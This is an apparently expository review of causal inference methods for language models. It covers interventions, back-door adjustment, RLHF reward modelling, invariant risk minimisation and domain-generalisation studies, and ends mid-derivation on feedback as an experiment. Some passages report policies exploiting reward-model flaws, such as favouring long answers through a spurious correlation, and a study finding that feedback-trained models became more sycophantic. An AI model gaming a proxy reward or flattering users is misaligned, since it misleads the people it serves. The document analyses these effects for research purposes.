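# Causal methods for language models: generalisation, fairness, data efficiency and learning from human feedback

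## The proposal and the ideas it uses

Language models learn from correlations. Predicting the next word in many texts teaches a model which words, topics and tones go together, and further training on people's ratings teaches it which answers people tend to approve of. Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen if somebody changed something. Researchers who want to combine it with language models hope for models that are more reliable when conditions change, treat groups of people more fairly and need less data.

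Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) write that RLHF requires human interventions, which is "naturally a causal paradigm". They suggest that research with rigorous attention to the underlying causal mechanism could improve generalisation, fairness, interpretability, computational efficiency and sample efficiency (how much a model gains from each example).

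That is nearly the whole argument. The commentary contains no training experiment and does not explain in detail why any of the five gains should follow. The sentence cites three works. One is a conference tutorial on causality for natural language processing. Another, *Shaking the foundations* by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), concerns models that wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about their task. The third is a survey by Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2023), *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models*. Its later, retitled version lists fifteen methods for building causal principles into generative models. Most of them generate images or tables, and only one generates text. None of the three works is a study of RLHF, so the passage only describes a possible benefit, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

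Zhang and colleagues based their commentary on public information up to March 2023. They judged what models could not do from sample answers by GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, printing one answer per question and reporting that repeated trials gave similar results. GPT-4 did well on causal questions that existing knowledge can answer, such as whether a minor spine injury might numb a shoulder. It did badly when it had to work out the answer from raw data or give a precise recommendation, such as which 100 of 1,000 dealers to enrol in a membership scheme. These results come from one system in one month, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

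Zhang and colleagues make two proposals, which people often confuse. The first is to use causal methods in training. Developers think about what causes what in the training data and design the training procedure accordingly, but the model itself never needs to answer a causal question. The second is to get the model to reason about causes, so that a doctor could use it to predict what a different dose would do. Zhang and colleagues saw two ways to do this. The model could call a separate causal program, much as it can call Python to multiply, or a new kind of training could build the ability into the model.

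Training a language model with causal methods and getting it to reason about causes are separate goals, and success at one does not establish success at the other. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a 2026 paper on a method called CausalRM, pursues the first. Its causally designed scoring model raised final-answer accuracy in mathematics by 1.5% on benchmarks resembling the training data and by 1.1% on benchmarks that did not. That result does not show whether the trained model can tell a cause from a correlation. Conversely, a model might answer every textbook question about confounding correctly even if its behaviour was learned from badly confounded click data.

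*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds of work, from pre-training to evaluation, but its coverage is uneven. It cites seventeen references for benchmarks and only three for alignment, the stage that includes RLHF, with one for each technique it covers. Wu and colleagues describe building causality into training as underexplored.

### Observing and intervening

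Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, introduce the basic ideas with a farmer, an example they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season T affects how long the farmer runs a sprinkler (D) and how much rain falls (R). Sprinkler and rain together determine how slippery the pavement is (S). Draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and the result is a causal graph: T → D, T → R, D → S, R → S. The graph lets one write the probability of any combination of values as a product, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes:

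p(t, d, r, s) = p(t) · p(d | t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

Now suppose the farmer wants to know what ten minutes of sprinkling does to the pavement. One way is to look back at the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes. Those days may be unusual. If the farmer sprinkles mostly in summer, they will mostly be summer days with little rain. The other way is to set the timer to ten minutes whatever the season. That is an intervention, written do(d), and its effect on the formula is to delete the factor that described how the farmer normally chooses:

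p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

Everything else stays as it was. In the graph, the arrow from T to D disappears.

The difference between conditioning and intervening is easy to see in image generators. Zhou and colleagues describe CausalGAN, which was trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women with moustaches. Conditioning on a moustache produces only men. If the moustache is instead set by intervention, gender still follows its own causes, so the model generates women with moustaches as well.

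In the farmer's case the season is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Kaddour and colleagues also give a medical case. A doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are fairly healthy. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will go with worse recoveries. If the records show how ill each patient was (call it u), an analyst can correct for this by comparing treatments within each level of illness and then averaging over the levels as they occur in the whole population:

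p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, u) · p(u), summing over u

This is back-door adjustment. Plain observation differs only in weighting each level by p(u | x), the distribution of illness among the people who received treatment x. If nobody recorded the illness and nothing else in the data can substitute for it, the effect is not identifiable, and collecting more records of the same sort will not help.

Statisticians often express the same ideas through potential outcomes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply this notation to human feedback. The prompt and responses that a rater sees are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. In principle, each rater has a choice for every set of texts they could have been shown, but the data contain only their choices for the texts they saw.

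Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which the recorded averages still equal the averages one wants. First, each recorded choice must be the rater's response to the texts recorded with it. Second, no unrecorded factor may influence both which texts a person sees and how that person chooses. Third, every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing. The propensity is the chance that a given person sees a given text. Overlap is the requirement that every relevant combination of text features and rater type has some chance of appearing.

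A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. Suppose a colleague of the farmer slips one day and breaks an arm. Would the pavement have been less slippery that day with the sprinkler off? Answering takes three steps: infer the unmeasured circumstances of that day from what did happen, switch the sprinkler off in the model, and recompute the slipperiness with those circumstances held fixed. This requires more than a graph: each variable needs an equation, including a term for whatever the graph leaves out. Pearl arranges observation, intervention and counterfactual as the rungs of a ladder, because data from a lower rung generally cannot answer a question on a higher one.

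These ideas are relevant to generalisation because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Ordinary machine learning assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Kaddour and colleagues describe causal assumptions as claims about one kind of shift, that which follows an intervention. A causal model therefore makes predictions only about specified changes, and the accuracy of those predictions depends on the accuracy of its graph.

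### How learning from human feedback works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that made RLHF standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, so that it would answer requests instead of continuing them, and then introduced feedback.

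The feedback loop starts from a prompt. The model writes two responses, A and B, and a person picks the better one. (Ouyang and colleagues speeded this up by having contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their set covered 33,000 prompts.) These choices then train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

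P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. The reward difference is the log odds that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. Only differences in reward matter, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not affect the predicted preferences.

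Last comes policy training. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them in this case), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues did not maximise the score alone. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

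r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised too strongly against it can get high scores for poor answers.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But these preferences are noisy. Training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with just under 70% accuracy.

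RLHF is also no longer the only training that follows pre-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) treats it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check an answer, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Lambert connects preference training mainly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. A causal analysis of human ratings therefore applies only to the part of training that uses those ratings.

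Fitting the reward model is a prediction problem, in which the model learns to predict which of the given texts people chose. Policy training then uses the model to change the texts, which makes the problem causal. Training will make answers longer, warmer or more hedged if the reward model scores such answers higher, so the reward model now needs to predict what people would think of a text that had been deliberately altered. It can get this wrong even if it accurately predicts people's choices among the original texts.

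Kaddour and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning in general is already causal, since the learner acts and sees what follows, but add that reinforcement learning and causal research have pursued different goals. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly maximised reward in simulators that supply as much data as they want, while causal researchers have mostly asked what they can learn from limited records when nobody can run the experiment. Zhang and colleagues make a related argument against relying on reinforcement learning alone, which is that naive versions work well only where interventions are easy to carry out. Human raters can't supply unlimited data as a simulator can, and the "causal paradigm" remark doesn't specify what collecting feedback intervenes on.

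### Enthusiasts and sceptics

An invented example shows how the two halves of the pipeline can diverge. A chat product has 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 sceptics, and each user receives one answer. Enthusiasts approve 90% of answers and sceptics approve 50%, whatever the length. Enthusiasts mostly use the desktop version, which tends to give long answers, so 80% of the answers they receive are long. Sceptics mostly use their phones, and 20% of the answers they receive are long. The company logs the thumbs-up votes, which are observational feedback because nobody randomised which answers users saw. The log looks like this.

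| | Long answers | Approvals | Short answers | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
| Sceptics | 200 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
| All users | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 1,000 | 580 (58%) |

If the company made every answer long, approval would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and it would be the same if every answer were short. The apparent 24-point advantage of long answers is due to user type, which is a confounder. In the simplest graph for this example, arrows run from user type to both length and approval, and none runs between length and approval. The 82% weights the two groups 80 to 20, as they occur among recipients of long answers, while the 70% under the intervention weights them 50 to 50, as they occur among all users.

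Suppose the company fits a reward model to the log, using the text but not the user type, and defines the reward as the log odds of approval. Long answers score about 1.52 and short ones about 0.32. With these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that users will prefer a long answer to an otherwise identical short one about 77% of the time, whereas users who do not care about length would split evenly. Length is now a spurious feature because it predicts approval in the training data without causing it. The policy will learn to write long answers. If it moves from the log's even mix of long and short answers to long ones only, its average reward rises from about 0.92 to 1.52, but approval stays at 70%.

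The error is easy to correct here because the table has a row for each group. Within each group, long and short answers have the same approval rate, and back-door adjustment gives 70% for both. Without a record of user type (or a good substitute), the company would have only the bottom row. If every enthusiast had received long answers and every sceptic short ones, overlap would fail, and the company could not compare long and short answers within either group, even with a perfect record of user type.

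Pairwise comparison would have blocked this route, since an enthusiast who judges both answers is generous to both, but it does not block every route. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, which draws answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise then shapes both the texts and the choices, even when each person compares two responses. This example is also harder than the one in the table because jargon has a real effect that differs between groups, so a single average may serve neither group well.

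The figures in the table also don't settle questions on the counterfactual rung. Half of the sceptics approve long answers and half approve short ones. These may be the same people, in which case length doesn't affect any sceptic's verdict. But they could be entirely different people, in which case length decides every sceptic's verdict and the opposite effects cancel out. Even a randomised trial that showed each person one answer would find 50% approval for both lengths in either case.

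If the company then swaps its layouts, so that sceptics receive long answers 80% of the time and enthusiasts 20%, approval of long answers falls to 58% and approval of short ones rises to 82%, even though nobody's taste has changed. A reward model fitted to the old log would wrongly predict more approval for long answers. Enthusiasts still approve 90% of answers and sceptics 50%, so a model built on those rates would remain accurate.

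## Deciding whether causal structure will help when the data change

The chat company's layout swap broke a model based on answer length but not one based on user type. More generally, according to the invariance argument, if the mechanism that produces the target stays fixed while other variables change, a predictor built on the target's direct causes will keep working, but other predictors may not.

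A small example shows what that is worth. Let Y be the target, X1 its cause and X2 its effect:

Y = X1 + N1

X2 = Y + N2

N1 and N2 are independent noise terms with mean zero and variance 1. X2 is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the target, as a symptom is of a disease. The causal predictor predicts that Y equals X1. It is off by N1, so its mean squared error is 1. The best predictor that uses both features is their average, (X1 + X2)/2. It is off by (N1 − N2)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5. Ignoring X2 therefore doubles the mean squared error on data like the training data.

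The reason to ignore it anyway is the worst case. Imagine an adversary who can set both features to any values, while Y still equals X1 plus noise. A predictor of the form a·X1 + b·X2 then has expected squared error

((1 − a)·x1 − b·x2)² + 1

where x1 and x2 are the values the adversary picks. Unless a = 1 and b = 0, extreme values make this as large as the adversary likes. The causal predictor's error stays at 1, so it has the best worst-case error, which statisticians call minimax.

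Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general form and credit it to Nicolai Meinshausen:

θ_causal = the θ that minimises the worst case, over all Q in 𝒬, of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here θ stands for the predictor's parameters, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that interventions on the features can produce. The result assumes that the recorded features include all the direct causes of Y. It also assumes that the new domain differs only through interventions on the features, which leave the mechanism for Y unchanged. The causal predictor is so conservative because those interventions may be arbitrarily large.

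Most real changes are milder. Suppose only the noise in X2 changes, from variance 1 to variance v, perhaps because a hospital buys a cheaper instrument. The average of the two features then has error 0.25 + 0.25v, so the causal predictor has lower error only when v exceeds 3.

| Noise variance in X2 | Causal predictor | Both features, old weights | Both features, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
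| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the error, v/(1 + v), after refitting the weights for the new domain. The error is always below 1 because even a noisy symptom carries some information, but refitting requires labelled data from the new domain.

The assumption of a fixed mechanism matters even more, because a causal predictor is well protected against changes in the features but can do badly when the mechanism changes. If the mechanism becomes Y = X1 + 2 + N1, the causal predictor's error rises to 5. The average of both features has an error of only 1.5, because X2 moves with Y and so the average picks up half of the change.

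### Invariant risk minimisation

The example started with a graph that somebody had already drawn, but images and text do not come with a list of variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find stable features automatically, using data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts from those features. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) formally states the condition that w must achieve the lowest possible error in every training environment at once. IRM minimises the total error over the environments subject to that condition.

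Suppose X2 has noise variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. When a classifier uses both features, the best weight on X2 is 1/2 in the first hospital and 1/5 in the second, so no single classifier of this kind is best in both. With X1 alone the best weight is 1 everywhere, so IRM would keep X1 and drop X2. But if the variance were 1 in both hospitals, nothing in the training data would lead IRM to drop X2, even if its noise grew later. IRM can therefore help only if the training environments already contain the kind of change the user is worried about.

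*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main theorem for invariant risk minimization covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) identified failures in linear and non-linear settings, where the method often did no better than ordinary training. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the practical version can miss natural invariances, do worse than ordinary training and depend heavily on which examples are in the sample.

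Two of IRM's inventors then ran the comparison that most reduced enthusiasm. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for selecting the final model. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools all the data and minimises the average error. When carefully implemented, it matched the state of the art on every dataset.

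IRM can still help a little in a setting that suits it, such as ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but misleads at test time. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM reached 72% accuracy on the shifted test with 500 training images, against 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91% and ordinary training 90%. Training on grey images, which hide the colour, gave 82% with 500 images and 93% with 2,000. So a developer who already knows which feature is spurious does better to remove it than to have an algorithm search for it.

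### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt asked whether models generalise better to new domains when they use only the causes that experts have picked by hand. This question is more basic than whether IRM works. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was a table of interpretable features about people, divided into domains. They trained the models on some domains and tested them on another.

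They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. A feature counted as anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it has no plausible effect on the target.

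The table for diagnosed diabetes had 25 features, and its domains were racial groups. The four causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because insulin can add weight and people change what they eat after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal features included high blood pressure, stroke and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

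Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of methods, from tree ensembles to neural networks, on each feature set and compared the best results. Using all features gave the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain on all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars. The arguably causal set also beat the strictly causal one on all 16. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

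Lower accuracy might be acceptable in exchange for stability, so Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than strictly causal models. The strictly causal models had the better gap only for hospital mortality, and they achieved it by predicting the majority label. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the shift gap did not differ detectably between models with all features and models with the arguably causal features.

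The result for anti-causal features is the hardest to reconcile with the simple version of the theory. In the five tasks that had such features, models using them alone did no better than a constant guess inside the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly outside it. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. The X1–X2 example predicts this for small changes, because a symptom that is unreliable by itself can still improve a prediction based on the causes.

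Eight tasks had enough training domains to apply IRM and four related causal methods, but none of the five improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely returned any. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is an effect.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features, so they repeated the analysis with single features removed or added and with 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full set of features. The exception was in ASSISTments, a task that involves predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where several subsets did better. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

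Their findings do not contradict the minimax theorem, because its assumptions probably do not hold in tables like these. Their own simulations confirmed that causal features predict better once the shift is strong enough, and they name two medical problems where earlier research suggests causal methods may be useful. They still place the burden of proof on people who recommend such methods. One explanation they offer for the pattern is that the domains may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, so a model that is close to optimal for each kind stays close to optimal in a new domain.

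However, part of the result comes from the number of features. The strictly causal set for hospital mortality had 5 features out of 7,491, and any model restricted that severely will lose information. The wider causal set is a fairer comparison. It performed nearly as well as the full set and was about as stable, so the study gives good reason not to discard features but much less reason to think that causal knowledge is harmful.

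### Explanations and replies

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain this by hidden confounding. If the distribution of an unrecorded confounder differs between places, the relation between the recorded features and the target will differ too, even if every underlying mechanism is the same. Their example is food stamps, where a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives the benefit. A feature that causes nothing can still improve predictions here if it carries information about the confounder. The chat company could be in this position if it records each user's device but not the user's type. Device would then predict approval because enthusiasts mostly use the desktop version, but a model restricted to recorded causes would have no features to use.

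Their theory implies that a model facing such shifts should learn relationships specific to each environment, because invariant features alone are not enough. The direct evidence for hidden confounding is weaker. They estimated how much information the environment gives about the target once the features are known on eight of the 16 tasks, and got values of about 1.9 to 2.1 for seven of them. These targets are yes-or-no outcomes, which can carry at most one bit, so the estimates cannot be right as absolute amounts. A state changing its eligibility rules would also produce a non-zero value, even without a confounder.

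Their accuracy figures are more useful. These are averages outside the training domain, in per cent:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx (penalises uneven error across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

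Every method performs worst with the strictly causal set. The arguably causal set is slightly ahead of the full set for three of the five methods. Using everything is therefore a good default for the strongest method in the table, but it isn't always the best choice.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study the case where a developer has plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new domain. In their example, a disease has two causes and two symptoms. Between the old and new populations, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its mechanism. Whatever t is, a model using only the causes has error 1, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 0.5. A model using all four features has error 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three when t is below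 about 1.2.

So an invariant rule that also uses a symptom whose mechanism will not change does better here than one that uses only the causes, but choosing that symptom requires knowing the particular shift. IRM would not find this rule in this example, because the two training populations differ only in one of the causes. It ends up with the ordinary four-feature model, whose error grows without limit as t increases.

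Kostin and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, how many new labels a developer needs to benefit from a list of candidate models. The number depends on the margin Δ, the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. With two candidates and ample old data, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better model with fewer than on the order of 1/Δ new labels. Large shifts create large margins, so causal knowledge helps when the shift is large but is hard to use when it is small.

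Other explanations concern the methods. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that most methods pursue conditions that would guarantee success given enough varied domains, but that nobody can verify with only a few. In doing so, the methods may discard information that any successful model needs. Behnam and Wang (2026) argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal graphs call for incompatible kinds of invariance. If the target causes the features, then among cases with the same target value, the distribution of the features should be the same in every environment. If the features cause the target, then among cases with the same features, the distribution of the target should be the same. Enforcing the wrong rule removes signal the model needs. Their method chooses between the rules during training, and they report the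 best accuracy to date on three DomainBed datasets, all of them images.

Some evidence from tabular data is also favourable. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas and Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, models using features that a rival method built from correlations did worse than models using the raw data. These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, because CAFE uses the graph as a soft preference, whereas they tested excluding non-causal variables entirely. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that does rely on direct causes alone. The paper reports high accuracy on patients aged 76 and over after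 training on younger ones, but acknowledges that non-causal variables may hold information the causal ones miss.

The objection that could most change the verdict is that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Across many of them, models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on unfamiliar data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern doesn't test whether spurious features do harm. If a spurious feature became misleading in the unfamiliar data, the models that relied on it most would score higher on familiar data and lower on unfamiliar data, and the pattern would disappear. Researchers had often taken the pattern as a sign that spurious features do little harm in practice. Most of the leading datasets that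 Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited show the pattern.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a harmful correlation. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. But the model matters for undiagnosed patients, who don't have the tube yet. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test is useful only if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes much noisier outside the training domain.

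This weakens DomainBed as evidence against causal methods but gives no evidence that they work. A developer who expects only the mild shifts found in the standard benchmarks still has no reason to give up ordinary training.

### What carries over to language models

The closest test on text is in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that averages were hiding the harmful cases. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the unfamiliar test data for subsets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. They chose each subset with one group of models and checked it with another.

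In CivilComments, one of the datasets, a model has to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the domains are the demographic groups that comments mention. A search using 710 language models, of types ranging from BERT to GPT-2, found a subset of about 25,000 of the 52,823 test comments in which the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was −0.3 or lower. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, roughly three-quarters of the data. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the searches were not just finding hard cases.

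A developer choosing a toxicity filter by its average score could therefore pick one that is worse on half of the comments. But the researchers searched for that subset, so the comments a filter receives in practice may not resemble it. The result also does not identify the spurious feature or show that a causal method would remove it. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, so the figure of one half is weak evidence of the size of the problem in current models.

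The other findings from tables are hard to transfer directly to language models. An expert can sort a table's columns into causes and effects, but a language model learns its own features from text, where tone, topic and length overlap in the same words. Nastl and Hardt's central experiment therefore has no exact counterpart for language models.

The direction of causation also varies from task to task. A film critic's opinion produces the words of the review, so a model that predicts the opinion from the words is inferring a cause from its effects. A rule that allowed only direct causes as inputs would exclude all the words. With human feedback, the answer's text influences the rater's verdict, so the model predicts an effect from its cause. Both tasks involve predicting a label from text, but they need different invariances in Behnam and Wang's scheme, and applying a method designed for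 one to the other may make the model worse.

It can be hard to tell whether test data are new to a model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that datasets collected from the web cover so many domains that they may already contain the test domain. The paper studies image models, but language models trained on the web raise the same difficulty. A model may score well on an "unfamiliar" benchmark because its training data were broad, whether or not it relies on stable features.

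*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where new inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. More varied text can reduce diversity shift by covering the missing region. It helps much less with a correlation that runs through all the text, such as raters everywhere preferring long answers. Policy training can then amplify that preference, which is closer to the theorem's large interventions than a move from California to Texas is.

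### Questions to settle before choosing a causal method

A developer should begin by stating, as a testable claim, which mechanism is supposed to stay fixed. For example, the chat company can check "Sceptics approve half of all answers, whatever layout they see" against records from different months or countries, while "Users' preferences are stable" is too vague to check. If approval among sceptics has already drifted with the layout unchanged, a causal predictor built on user type will drift too. If the company doesn't record an important cause, the developer may do better to add a feature that stands in for it, even if that feature has no causal effect itself.

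The next step is to specify what will change. A new layout alters which answers people see, a new market brings in different people, and a new policy model writes answers unlike any in the log. Each change can break different arrows in the graph. Features downstream of a changing variable are suspect, but features caused by the label are worth keeping if the mechanisms that produce them are stable. If past data contain several environments that differ in the relevant way, IRM or one of its successors may be able to learn from those differences. If the environments differ only in other ways, the method cannot detect which features the change will make unreliable, and removing a known spurious feature by hand is more promising.

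Whether a causal predictor is worth using depends on how much the data change. In the X1–X2 example, its error is 0.5 higher than the ordinary predictor's if nothing changes, and the two errors are equal when the noise variance in X2 reaches 3. A developer can estimate this crossover point by simulation before any expensive training, then label a small sample from the new domain and compare the two models on it. The errors differ by 1 at a variance of 7 but by only 0.1 at 3.4, so by Kostin and colleagues' rule the comparison at 3.4 needs about ten times as many labels. If the sample shows no clear difference between the models, the true difference in that domain is probably small, and the ordinary model is usually the simpler choice. The case for the causal predictor is strongest where nobody can collect such a sample in advance and one large failure would do more harm than many small errors.

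## Collecting human feedback as an experiment

How a lab collects feedback affects what a reward model can learn about causes. One way to test the "causal paradigm" remark by Zhang, Bauer and colleagues is to ask who set the prompt, the responses, the screen layout and the model.

### Who sets what

The responses are the part of feedback collection that comes closest to a randomised trial. Software samples two responses to a prompt, using no information about the rater beyond what the prompt contains, so people who face the same prompt are assigned responses at random. This is true even if the raters wrote the prompt themselves, but not if the product feeds a user's profile or past chats into the model, because the responses then depend on the person too.

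In a live chat, though, the user who rates the answer also wrote the prompt, and so partly chose the treatment. In the earlier example, suppose medical experts make up 10% of a product's users but write 80% of the questions about a certain drug interaction. Suppose also that 90% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. In the chat log, 78% of the choices will favour the technical answer (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). If the lab gave the same question to a random sample of users, only 36% would choose it (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%).

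Both figures are correct. If the model will keep answering this question for the people who ask it, the lab needs the 78% figure, and random assignment would have given the lab a misleading one. But the 78% figure can mislead if a reward model generalises from it to other prompts, whose writers mostly aren't experts, or if a new group of people starts asking the question.

Randomising whole answers also doesn't randomise their features separately. Long answers tend to be more complete, so comparing a long answer with a short one is like testing a pill that combines several drugs. The comparison can show that people prefer the long answer, but not that they prefer it because of its length.

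Later turns of a conversation are less like an experiment than the opening turn. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries write prompts and rate answers from up to four models. Each conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest, so the later answers depended on the participant's earlier ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people. Over a long conversation, a link between length and preference could arise because long answers win people over or because people talk more with a model they already like. They therefore looked at opening answers, where each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose the answer. The length of these answers was fixed before participants chose, but longer answers may still have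 been better in other ways.

Training on feedback is a different kind of intervention, in which the lab changes the model's weights and therefore everything the model writes. PRISM-X tested this kind of intervention by having participants compare four models blind, on the same opening prompt and in random screen positions. Two of the models had received further training on PRISM feedback. Their answers scored 0.50 points higher than those of the other two on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points on a 100-point preference rating, after adjustment for length and three other traits. If a lab collects its next round of feedback on such a model, participants will be comparing more flattering answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues add that features crowded out by training become rarer in later data, so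 one round of training can remove contrasts needed in the next round.

| What varies | What usually sets it | Resembles a randomised experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers to a given prompt | The lab's sampler | Yes, unless the model has information about the user |
| One feature of an answer, such as length | The model, along with many other features | No |
| The prompt | The user in live chat, the lab in assigned tasks | Only if the lab assigns prompts at random |
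| Screen position | The lab's software | Only if the software randomises it |
| Answers in later turns | Earlier answers and choices | No |
| The model after training | The lab, using the feedback | Only if people compare models under random assignment |

### Texts as treatments

Each of the three conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set for reading feedback causally has its own place in a short derivation. Write L(x; y, y′) for a person's potential outcome, which is 1 if that person would pick answer y over answer y′ to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The target is E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of the population that would pick y, including for texts that nobody has seen yet. The argument from the data to the target has two steps:

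E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

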